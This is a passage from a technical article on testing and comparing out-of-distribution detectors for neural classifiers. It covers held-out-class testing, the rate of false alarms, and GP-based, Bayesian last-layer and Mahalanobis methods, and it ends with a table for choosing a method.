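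### Testing on held-out classes

Anyone who builds an emulator for their own classifier will have to test it themselves. The first outliers can come from a class left out when retraining the network, as suggested earlier for comparing layers. For digits, leaving out each class in turn requires ten networks, each trained on nine digits. The missing digit is a demanding test because it has the same format, stroke width and background as the others.

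The held-out class has to be missing from the data for both the network and the detector. The faulty benchmark in *Decodable but Not Detectable* left office memos in both. The same mistake with an emulator would give memos their own GP and threshold, and the detector would correctly accept about 95% of them.

The paper repeats the mistake on purpose with image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the supposedly new class in the detector's data, the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors had an AUROC between 25% and 78%. Removing the class from the detector's data, without retraining the network, raised the range to 81% to 100%. The second range is probably higher than it would be for a truly new class, because the network had been trained on the removed classes.

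It also offers a quick check that needs no retraining, which is to train a linear classifier, with labels, to separate the supposed outliers from the known data on the same features. If the classifier reaches an AUROC of 95% or more while the best ordinary detector stays below 65%, the outlier class may have leaked into the detector's data. This rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. The false alarm came from a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, a pair that is hard to separate, so a positive result is only a reason to check the data.

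### Near, far and altered inputs

Held-out classes are near outliers, so the test should also include far ones, and the results for each outlier set should be reported separately. If Chen and colleagues had reported only the average over their four outlier sets for digits, which was 94%, readers would not have seen the weak result on clothing. Far outliers are worth including even though they look easy to detect, as the house numbers in the photograph experiment show.

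An input can also be unusual without belonging to a new class. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish semantic shift, where the class is new, from covariate shift, where the class is known but the style, image quality or setting has changed. Of the 21 detectors they tested on both, only their own ranked among the top three on every combination of dataset and network. A detector chosen for its results on new classes may therefore do poorly on damaged images, and Chen and colleagues did not test their emulator on damaged images.

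Altered inputs are easy to make by adding blur, noise, rotation or brightness changes at several strengths to test images of known classes. The tester can then record the network's accuracy and the share of images the detector flags at each strength. A useful detector flags more images as accuracy falls. If it flags half of the slightly blurred digits that the network still classifies correctly, the user has to decide whether those are false alarms, because an image can be "out-of-distribution" even when the network classifies it correctly.

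If someone might try to fool the system, the test should include attempts to do so. The tester can start from an outlier that the detector flags and change its pixels in small steps, each chosen to lower the outlier score. This is straightforward for an emulator because the squared exponential kernel is smooth and a computer can calculate how the network's features respond to pixel changes. If a change too small to see gets the image accepted, the detector does not protect against deliberate attacks, however well it does on accidental outliers.

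### Baselines on the same features

A test should compare the GP with simpler detectors that use the same features, data split and rule for setting thresholds. The two most useful are the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbor distance, which is the distance from the new input to its k-th closest training example. The test should also include the GP's variance alone, as well as softmax confidence and the energy score, which take almost no extra work to add.

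Elaborate detectors can lose this comparison. The memo problem was discovered during tests of a detector that randomly switches off parts of a network and records how the features change. In the corrected tests, *Decodable but Not Detectable* compared this detector with a plain Mahalanobis distance on the network's features in 12 settings, and the plain distance did better in ten.

Rerunning the baselines is safer than copying their published scores. For near outliers to MNIST, *OpenOOD* lists an AUROC of 98.0% for Mahalanobis, while Rajasekaran and colleagues list 73.9%. Their figure is lower because Mahalanobis scores only 50.2% on pictures of letters in their table. Saito and colleagues list 87.30% for the nearest-neighbor detector on ImageNet and credit the figure to *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*. The available version of that paper lists 90.97%, though they may have used an earlier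 version. Using the higher figure reduces GP-Adapter's lead over the nearest-neighbor detector from 4.8 percentage points to 1.2.

The AUROC must be computed from the scores, not from the decisions. If the emulator has one GP per class, a KL score of 3 may be typical in one class and extreme in another. Converting each score to a p-value within its predicted class, with the formula given earlier for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, puts all the classes on one scale. An AUROC computed from those p-values then matches how the detector works with a separate threshold for each class. If the AUROC is well below 50%, the experiment should be checked for faults before drawing any conclusion about the method.

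The last step is to repeat the test with several training runs. When *FA* ran one prompt-learning method four times with a single training image per class, FPR95 on iNaturalist averaged 20.6% with a standard deviation of 10.2 percentage points, so one lucky run could have shown half the average rate. With 16 images per class, averages over the four outlier sets usually varied by less than half a point of AUROC, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two methods means little in that setting.

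### How many alarms are real

The earlier example with 10 outliers among 10,000 inputs showed that most alarms can be false when outliers are rare. In general, if a share p of inputs are outliers, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then the share of alarms that are real is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

For the digit detector with FashionMNIST outliers, d is 75.6% and f is 4.5%. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier, then 100,000 inputs include 100 outliers, and the detector catches about 76 of them. It also flags about 4,535 of the 99,900 ordinary digits, so only about 1.6% of its 4,611 alarms are for actual outliers.

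| Outliers among the inputs | Real alarms, 75.6% detection | Real alarms, 100% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The first row is for a benchmark with equal numbers of known inputs and outliers, like those Chen and colleagues used. AUROC is the same in every row. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that the area under the precision-recall curve, another common summary, changes with the share of outliers. This area is informative only if the test set has about the same share of outliers as the user expects in practice.

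The right-hand column shows that catching every outlier would hardly help when outliers are rare, so the false-alarm rate has to come down. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier and detection stays at 75.6%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%, sixty times lower than in the experiment, for half of the alarms to be real. Detection would fall under such a strict threshold, and nobody has measured by how much. The rank rule would also need more than 1,300 validation images in each class to set that threshold, but Chen and colleagues had about 200. Checking the false-alarm rate would take a large test set as well, since 3,000 ordinary digits would produce only two or three false alarms.

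Whether 1.6% is acceptable depends on how much effort each alarm takes to handle. If a person has to examine every flagged input, 4,611 examinations to find 76 outliers may be too many. If the system can ask for a second photograph or pass the input to a slower model, each alarm takes little effort, and the detector reduces the share of outliers among accepted inputs from 0.1% to 0.026%.

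## Other Gaussian-process designs and simpler detectors

An emulator is one of several ways to use a Gaussian process (GP) for OOD detection. Some designs build the GP into the network, which must then be retrained. Others, like the emulator, leave the network unchanged. Some detectors use no GP and take much less computation.

### Networks trained with a GP output layer

Liu and colleagues introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) in 2020. It replaces the network's final linear layer with a GP and trains the GP together with the rest of the network. A constraint on the earlier layers is meant to prevent feature collapse.

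The constraint applies to residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), the block's input plus a learned correction. If g never changes by more than α times the change in its input, and α is below 1, two inputs leave the block at least 1 − α times as far apart as they entered it. After ten blocks, distances are at least 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of their original size if α = 0.1, and at least 0.5¹⁰ = 0.1% if α = 0.5. SNGP limits α by measuring how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector and scaling the matrix down if the stretch exceeds a chosen bound.

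Users often set the bound too high to guarantee that distances are preserved. The software library *probly* (2026) uses a bound of 6, which would permit the correction g(x) = −x. A block with that correction outputs zero for every input. Liu and colleagues found that convolutional layers need a loose bound to perform well, and they ask whether some other mechanism preserves the distances.

An exact GP would be too slow to train along with the network, so SNGP approximates the squared exponential kernel with 1,024 random cosine functions of the features. If φ(x) is the column of their values, φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is close to k(x, x′). The variance for a class is then

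φ(x)ᵀ [I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ]⁻¹ φ(x)

where pᵢ is the network's probability of that class for training image i. One pass through the training data gives the sum, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of images instead of its cube.

Unlike the emulator's variance, this variance depends directly on the network's predictions. Suppose 5,000 training images of a class have nearly the same φ. If the network gives each a probability of 0.999, the variance at that φ falls to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, of the prior variance. If it gives each 0.99999, the variance is still 95% of the prior variance, so a very confident network looks uncertain about its own training data. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) avoids this problem by omitting the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and using one variance for all classes.

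Liu and colleagues tested SNGP, and each of its two parts alone, on a large residual network. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over ten training runs, and the time per CIFAR-10 image.

| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers as outliers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 as outliers | CIFAR-100, house numbers as outliers | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 as outliers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
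| Ordinary network | 78.1% | 83.5% | 88.2% | 74.5% | 3.9 ms |
| Constraint only | 97.4% | 85.9% | 87.9% | 74.5% | 5.2 ms |
| GP layer only | 97.6% | 88.7% | 87.6% | 74.6% | 5.6 ms |
| SNGP | 99.0% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 80.1% | 6.3 ms |
| Ten ordinary networks, averaged | 96.4% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 78.0% | 38.1 ms |

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the two parts helped only in combination. Classification accuracy was practically unchanged on both datasets. The 78.1% in the first row is odd, because the ordinary network was worse at detecting house numbers than CIFAR-100 photographs, even though the photographs look much more like its training data. The 21-point gain there probably overstates the benefit. Liu and colleagues also scored outliers with the Dempster-Shafer metric rather than the GP's variance. That metric depends on the same sum of exponentiated logits as the energy score.

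A similar test on text used the language model BERT to recognize requests that fell outside a chatbot's 150 services. SNGP reached an AUROC of 96.9%, compared with 89.7% for ordinary BERT and 96.4% for an ensemble of ten BERT models. The ensemble took about five times as long as SNGP.

SNGP is still a common baseline. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) counts it among the strongest single-model methods, but notes that it misses the uncertainty revealed when separately trained networks disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained a small network with SNGP from scratch and found higher uncertainty on OOD images. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) combines SNGP with conformal prediction to diagnose cancer from tissue slides.

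*Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Popescu, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) replaces the activation functions inside a network with GPs. The network labels tissue in brain scans. It was nearly as accurate as U-Net, a standard network for this task, and was better than earlier Bayesian networks at detecting scans with abnormalities such as tumors.

Retraining takes a lot of compute and may be impossible for a classifier already in use. But it can preserve differences between inputs that the original network discards and that no emulator of that network can recover.

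### A GP on the network's weights

*Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Patane and colleagues, 2026) introduces FiD-GP, which places the GP on the network's weights instead of its outputs. A small matrix U, usually 128 by 128, summarizes the much larger weight matrix of a layer. A normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns a simple probability distribution into a complicated one, describes the uncertainty about U. The full network has to be trained with the FiD-GP layers in place.

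FiD-GP scores an input by multiplying each feature of a layer by the gradient of the loss with respect to that feature, computing the loss as if the predicted label were correct. It then projects the resulting vector onto the span of the rows of U and subtracts the projection. The length of the remaining vector is the outlier score. For example, if the rows spanned only the first of two axes, the vector (3, 4) would leave (0, 4), giving a score of 4. Scoring takes one forward and one backward pass.

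On CIFAR-100, using FiD-GP in every layer cut the number of parameters from 11.2 million to 5.5 million but took about 11 times as much computation as the ordinary network. Using it in four layers took two to five times as much.

Lin and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.9% for telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, which is hard to accept without a replication. Established detectors reach about 80% on near outliers to CIFAR-100, and the FiD-GP network labels only 76% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. The comparison included two other Bayesian methods but no distance-based detector. A detector of that kind might have revealed a trivial difference between the two sets of images, such as how they were prepared. The scores plotted for this pair range only from about 0.0599 to 0.0607, so a slight drift in the features could move many inputs across a threshold.

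The paper describes the detection as theoretically guaranteed, but the guarantee requires S > 2‖E‖, where E is the error in reconstructing the weights from U, and S is the smallest remainder that any input of length one would leave if that error were zero. Lin and colleagues measured about 0.15 for S and 0.03 for ‖E‖. They concede that they cannot prove the condition, because the outliers are unknown during training.

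Another problem is that the printed condition doesn't refer to the training distribution. If we swapped the in-distribution inputs and the outliers, the condition would stay the same, and the argument would "prove" that outliers get lower scores. The argument works if S covers only outliers and in-distribution inputs leave no remainder apart from the error, but then checking the condition requires outliers.

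### Predicting the network's mistakes

In *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2022), Qiu and Miikkulainen fit a GP to an already trained network, as Chen and colleagues do, but mainly to find mistakes on familiar inputs. Their method, RED, gives each training input a target of 1 if the network classified it correctly and 0 if not. It subtracts the softmax confidence from this target and fits the GP to the difference. An input that the network got wrong with 90% confidence has a difference of −0.9.

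For a new input, RED adds the predicted difference to the softmax confidence, and a low total indicates a likely mistake. Far from the training data, the predicted difference returns to zero. If the network classifies an airplane there as a cat with 99.8% confidence, the total stays at 99.8%, and only the GP's variance can flag the input.

RED adds two kernels, one on the input features and one on the softmax outputs. If the airplane has the same softmax outputs as many cats, the output kernel gives it a high similarity to them, and only the input kernel's share of the variance stays high.

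Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 datasets from a public collection. It detected mistakes significantly better than softmax confidence on 87 of them and significantly worse on none. They also created artificial outliers by drawing random values with the same mean and variance as the data. RED's variance detected these significantly better than softmax confidence on 101 datasets and worse on 9. The gain was smaller for a CIFAR-10 network with images of house numbers as outliers, where average precision rose from 83.0% to 86.3%. For images, the GP's input features were the network's logits, which contain less information than the penultimate layer.

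A GP's targets affect its variance only through the kernel settings, so training the GP on the network's mistakes probably contributes little to OOD detection. RED is a better choice when mistakes on familiar inputs are the main concern. It needs some misclassified examples, so it doesn't work for a network that made no mistakes on its training and validation data.

### Softmax confidence combined with a density model

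Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2026), in *GPify*, imitate a GP classifier without fitting one. They train a normalizing flow to estimate the density of a finished network's features. For a new input they compute r, the share of reference samples whose density is no higher than the input's, and combine it with the softmax confidence p:

confidence = (p − 1/C) r + 1/C

With C = 100 classes and p = 0.95, an input with r = 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.48. If r is 0.001, the confidence is 0.011, barely above the 0.01 of a random guess. A GP classifier's confidence also falls to that of a random guess for inputs far from its training data.

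The rank r is essentially the p-value used earlier to set thresholds, and a p-value isn't the probability that an input is in-distribution. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues nevertheless interpret the formula's result as the probability that the input is in-distribution and the label is correct. For ordinary inputs, r is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5, so the formula roughly halves their confidence. The result can still be used to rank inputs, but a confidence of 0.48 doesn't mean a 48% chance that the label is right.

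They trained four networks on 100 ImageNet classes and used 50 other classes as outliers. They trained the flow on 4,000 images outside the network's training set, because the network's own training images worked worse. The table gives the AUROC.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Flow alone | GPify, images as reference | GPify, samples from the flow as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 83.9% | 93.7% |
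| EfficientNet-B0 | 75.9% | 75.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| ViT-B16 | 72.5% | 76.4% | 78.6% | 75.9% |
| Swin-B | 81.8% | 81.5% | 82.5% | 84.6% |

Changing the reference set rescales r without reordering the inputs, so the ten-point jump for ResNet34 is surprising, and no other network shows a similar one. Without that result, GPify ranges from half a point below the flow alone to about three points above it. Results also varied on images altered to fool the network. For alterations that left the network over 99% confident in the wrong label, the AUROC was 98.8% with ResNet34 but 1.9% with EfficientNet-B0, where GPify rated the altered images as more trustworthy than the real ones.

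Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues compared GPify with an actual GP only on toy problems and in plots of handwritten digits, so it is unknown which detects outliers better.

### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer keeps a probability distribution over the final layer's weights instead of a single value for each. If the weights for a class have covariance Σ and the features are h(x), the class score has variance h(x)ᵀΣh(x). This is the variance of a GP with a linear kernel, so it has the weakness described earlier. Inputs with small features get low variance regardless of where the training data lie.

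Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, use this variance to adjust the network's confidence. They divide all the class scores of an input by

s(x) = √(1 + q‖h(x)‖² + h(x)ᵀΣh(x))

where the constant q keeps the uncertainty from vanishing as training data accumulate. A larger s(x) lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class.

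They tested the method on frozen features from the largest model they used from DINOv3, a family of vision models that Meta pretrained without labels. They compared it with an ordinary last layer and with VBLL, an earlier Bayesian last layer. The table gives FPR95, averaged over ten runs.

| In-distribution data and outliers | Ordinary layer | VBLL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
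| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The outlier score was softmax confidence, which depends on the variance only through s(x). The new layer's average weights also differ from those of the other layers and classify slightly better, so the variance may explain only part of the improvement.

The features seem to matter more than the type of last layer. Gul and colleagues tested softmax confidence with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and it accepted 46.3% of CIFAR-100 images as in-distribution. With DINOv3 features and an ordinary last layer, the figure is 3.7%. The two experiments differ in other ways, and DINOv3 may have seen similar objects during pretraining, but replacing the ordinary layer with a Bayesian one improves the result by only about two more percentage points.

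The layer adds one covariance matrix of about 3 megabytes, regardless of the number of classes, and the rest of the network needs no retraining. Marković and colleagues also tried retraining the whole network on ImageNet. Detection of ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of known classes, peaked partway through training and then declined with all three last layers, although accuracy held steady or improved. A detector should therefore be refitted and retested after any fine-tuning.

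### Mahalanobis detectors

A Mahalanobis detector models the features of each class as a normal distribution with its own mean μ꜀ and a covariance Σ that all classes share. The outlier score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

min over c of (h(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ꜀)

Fitting it takes averages and one matrix inversion, with no optimizer or length-scales. Müller and Hein showed that dividing each feature vector by its length first usually helps.

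The relative Mahalanobis distance also subtracts the distance to the mean of all the data, measured with the overall covariance. In a direction where the classes don't differ, an unusual value raises both distances by about the same amount, so the effect cancels. This removes irrelevant variation, but it can hide an outlier that is unusual only in such a direction. Long length-scales in a GP can have a similar effect.

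Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, show that this score closely approximates the outlier probability in a Dirichlet process mixture, a model in which any new input may belong to a class not seen before. The odds that an input belongs to a known class are

Σₖ Nₖ p(x | class k) / [α p(x | new class)]

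where Nₖ is the number of training images in class k and α controls how common new classes are. This partly answers the objection by Li and colleagues that a density model describes only the known data. The mixture also has a density for outliers, which it gets by assuming that new classes are scattered in the same way as the known ones.

The mixture can also give each class its own covariance, with a prior that pulls it toward the average. Linderman and colleagues tried a full matrix per class, a diagonal one, and a "coupled" diagonal one, in which a class's variances tend to be large or small together. The table gives the AUROC on the OpenOOD benchmark.

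| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.4% / 91.8% | 80.3% / 78.9% | 75.8% / 86.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 85.4% / 90.2% | 58.9% / 69.3% | 79.0% / 92.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.4% | 80.2% / 83.0% | 80.0% / 92.6% |
| Full covariance per class | 90.6% / 93.5% | 79.2% / 81.2% | 70.7% / 86.3% |
| Diagonal covariance per class | 89.1% / 90.9% | 79.2% / 82.9% | 80.6% / 90.9% |
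| Coupled diagonal | 88.3% / 90.7% | 78.1% / 79.3% | 81.0% / 90.7% |

Full matrices worked best on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class and 512 features. They overfitted on ImageNet, despite the prior. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class and 768 features, and its 1,000 full matrices contain 295 million distinct numbers. A GP with separate length-scales for each class may also overfit when classes are small.

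Kim and Yoon's MahaVar computes the Mahalanobis score on normalized features and subtracts a multiple of the variance of the input's squared distances across classes. Squared distances of 1, 9, 9 and 9, which are typical of an in-distribution input, have a variance of 12, while 7, 9, 9 and 9 have a variance of 0.75. GP-Adapter similarly uses the spread of its predictive variances.

Averaged over three ImageNet networks and five outlier datasets, MahaVar lowered FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. Plain Mahalanobis had 62.9%, so most of the improvement over it comes from normalization. On SSB-Hard, the hardest dataset, FPR95 was still 75.9%. Kim and Yoon chose the multiple on validation data that included outliers, which a developer without outliers can't do. They also tried a ratio-based version with nothing to tune. On ResNet-50, its FPR95 was 40.0%, slightly better than the tuned version's 41.3%.

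### What a GP adds to one Gaussian per class

A single normal distribution describes a class well if its features form one rounded cluster. Suppose instead that handwritten 7s form two clusters, at −3 for those without a crossbar and at 3 for those with one. A normal distribution fitted to all the 7s has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 3. Under this distribution, an outlier at 0 counts as the most typical 7 possible, while real 7s lie about one standard deviation from the mean.

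A GP with a training point at each cluster and θ = 1 gives the outlier almost the full prior variance. The same happens when a class is curved, for example when an outlier lies in the middle of a ring. But the advantage depends on the length-scale. With θ = 100, the outlier at 0 gets only 1.6% of the prior variance, while an input at 6, equally far from the nearest cluster, gets 9%. Maximum likelihood tends to give long length-scales at the penultimate layer, so the fitted GP may lose the flexibility it was chosen for.

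Compared with a Mahalanobis detector, the GP detector mainly needs more computation for fitting and more memory. For 1,000 classes and 768 features, a Mahalanobis detector stores about 1.4 million numbers, or 11 megabytes in double precision. The matrices K for the same number of classes, with 1,300 images each, take up 13.5 gigabytes. Scoring an input takes one to two million multiplications with either method, if the GP detector evaluates only one GP.

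Nearest-neighbor distance also handles curved and divided classes, and it has no length-scales to fit. In Kim and Yoon's tests, its AUROC was higher than that of Mahalanobis distance on normalized features with CIFAR-10 (91.8% against 90.8%), but lower with CIFAR-100 (78.4% against 82.8%) and ImageNet (83.4% against 87.8%). On these benchmarks, following the shape of a class seems to matter less than scaling the features well. A GP can in principle do both, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare their GP with a nearest-neighbor detector.

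### Choosing a method

For a classifier that is already trained, Mahalanobis distance on normalized features is the sensible starting point, since it takes little computation and researchers have tested it on many networks. An emulator is worth the extra computation if it is better at detecting inputs from classes left out of training.

| Situation | Suitable choice | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
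| Finished classifier, one compact cluster per class | Mahalanobis distance on normalized features | Almost none |
| Finished classifier, curved or divided classes | Nearest-neighbor distance, then a GP emulator scored by its variance | Length-scales short enough to detect gaps |
| Few images per class compared with the number of features | Relative Mahalanobis distance with one shared covariance | Can miss outliers that differ only where the classes do not |
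| A new network, or one whose features collapse | SNGP | Full training and a somewhat slower network |
| A new last layer on a large pretrained model | Bayesian last layer, compared with Mahalanobis distance on the same features | Little evidence yet that the variance itself helps |
| Mistakes on familiar inputs matter most | RED | Needs examples of mistakes |
| One ranking for both mistakes and foreign inputs | GPify | Held-out images to train the flow; gains vary by network |
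| Realistic outliers are available for tuning | MahaVar | May do worse on other kinds of outlier |
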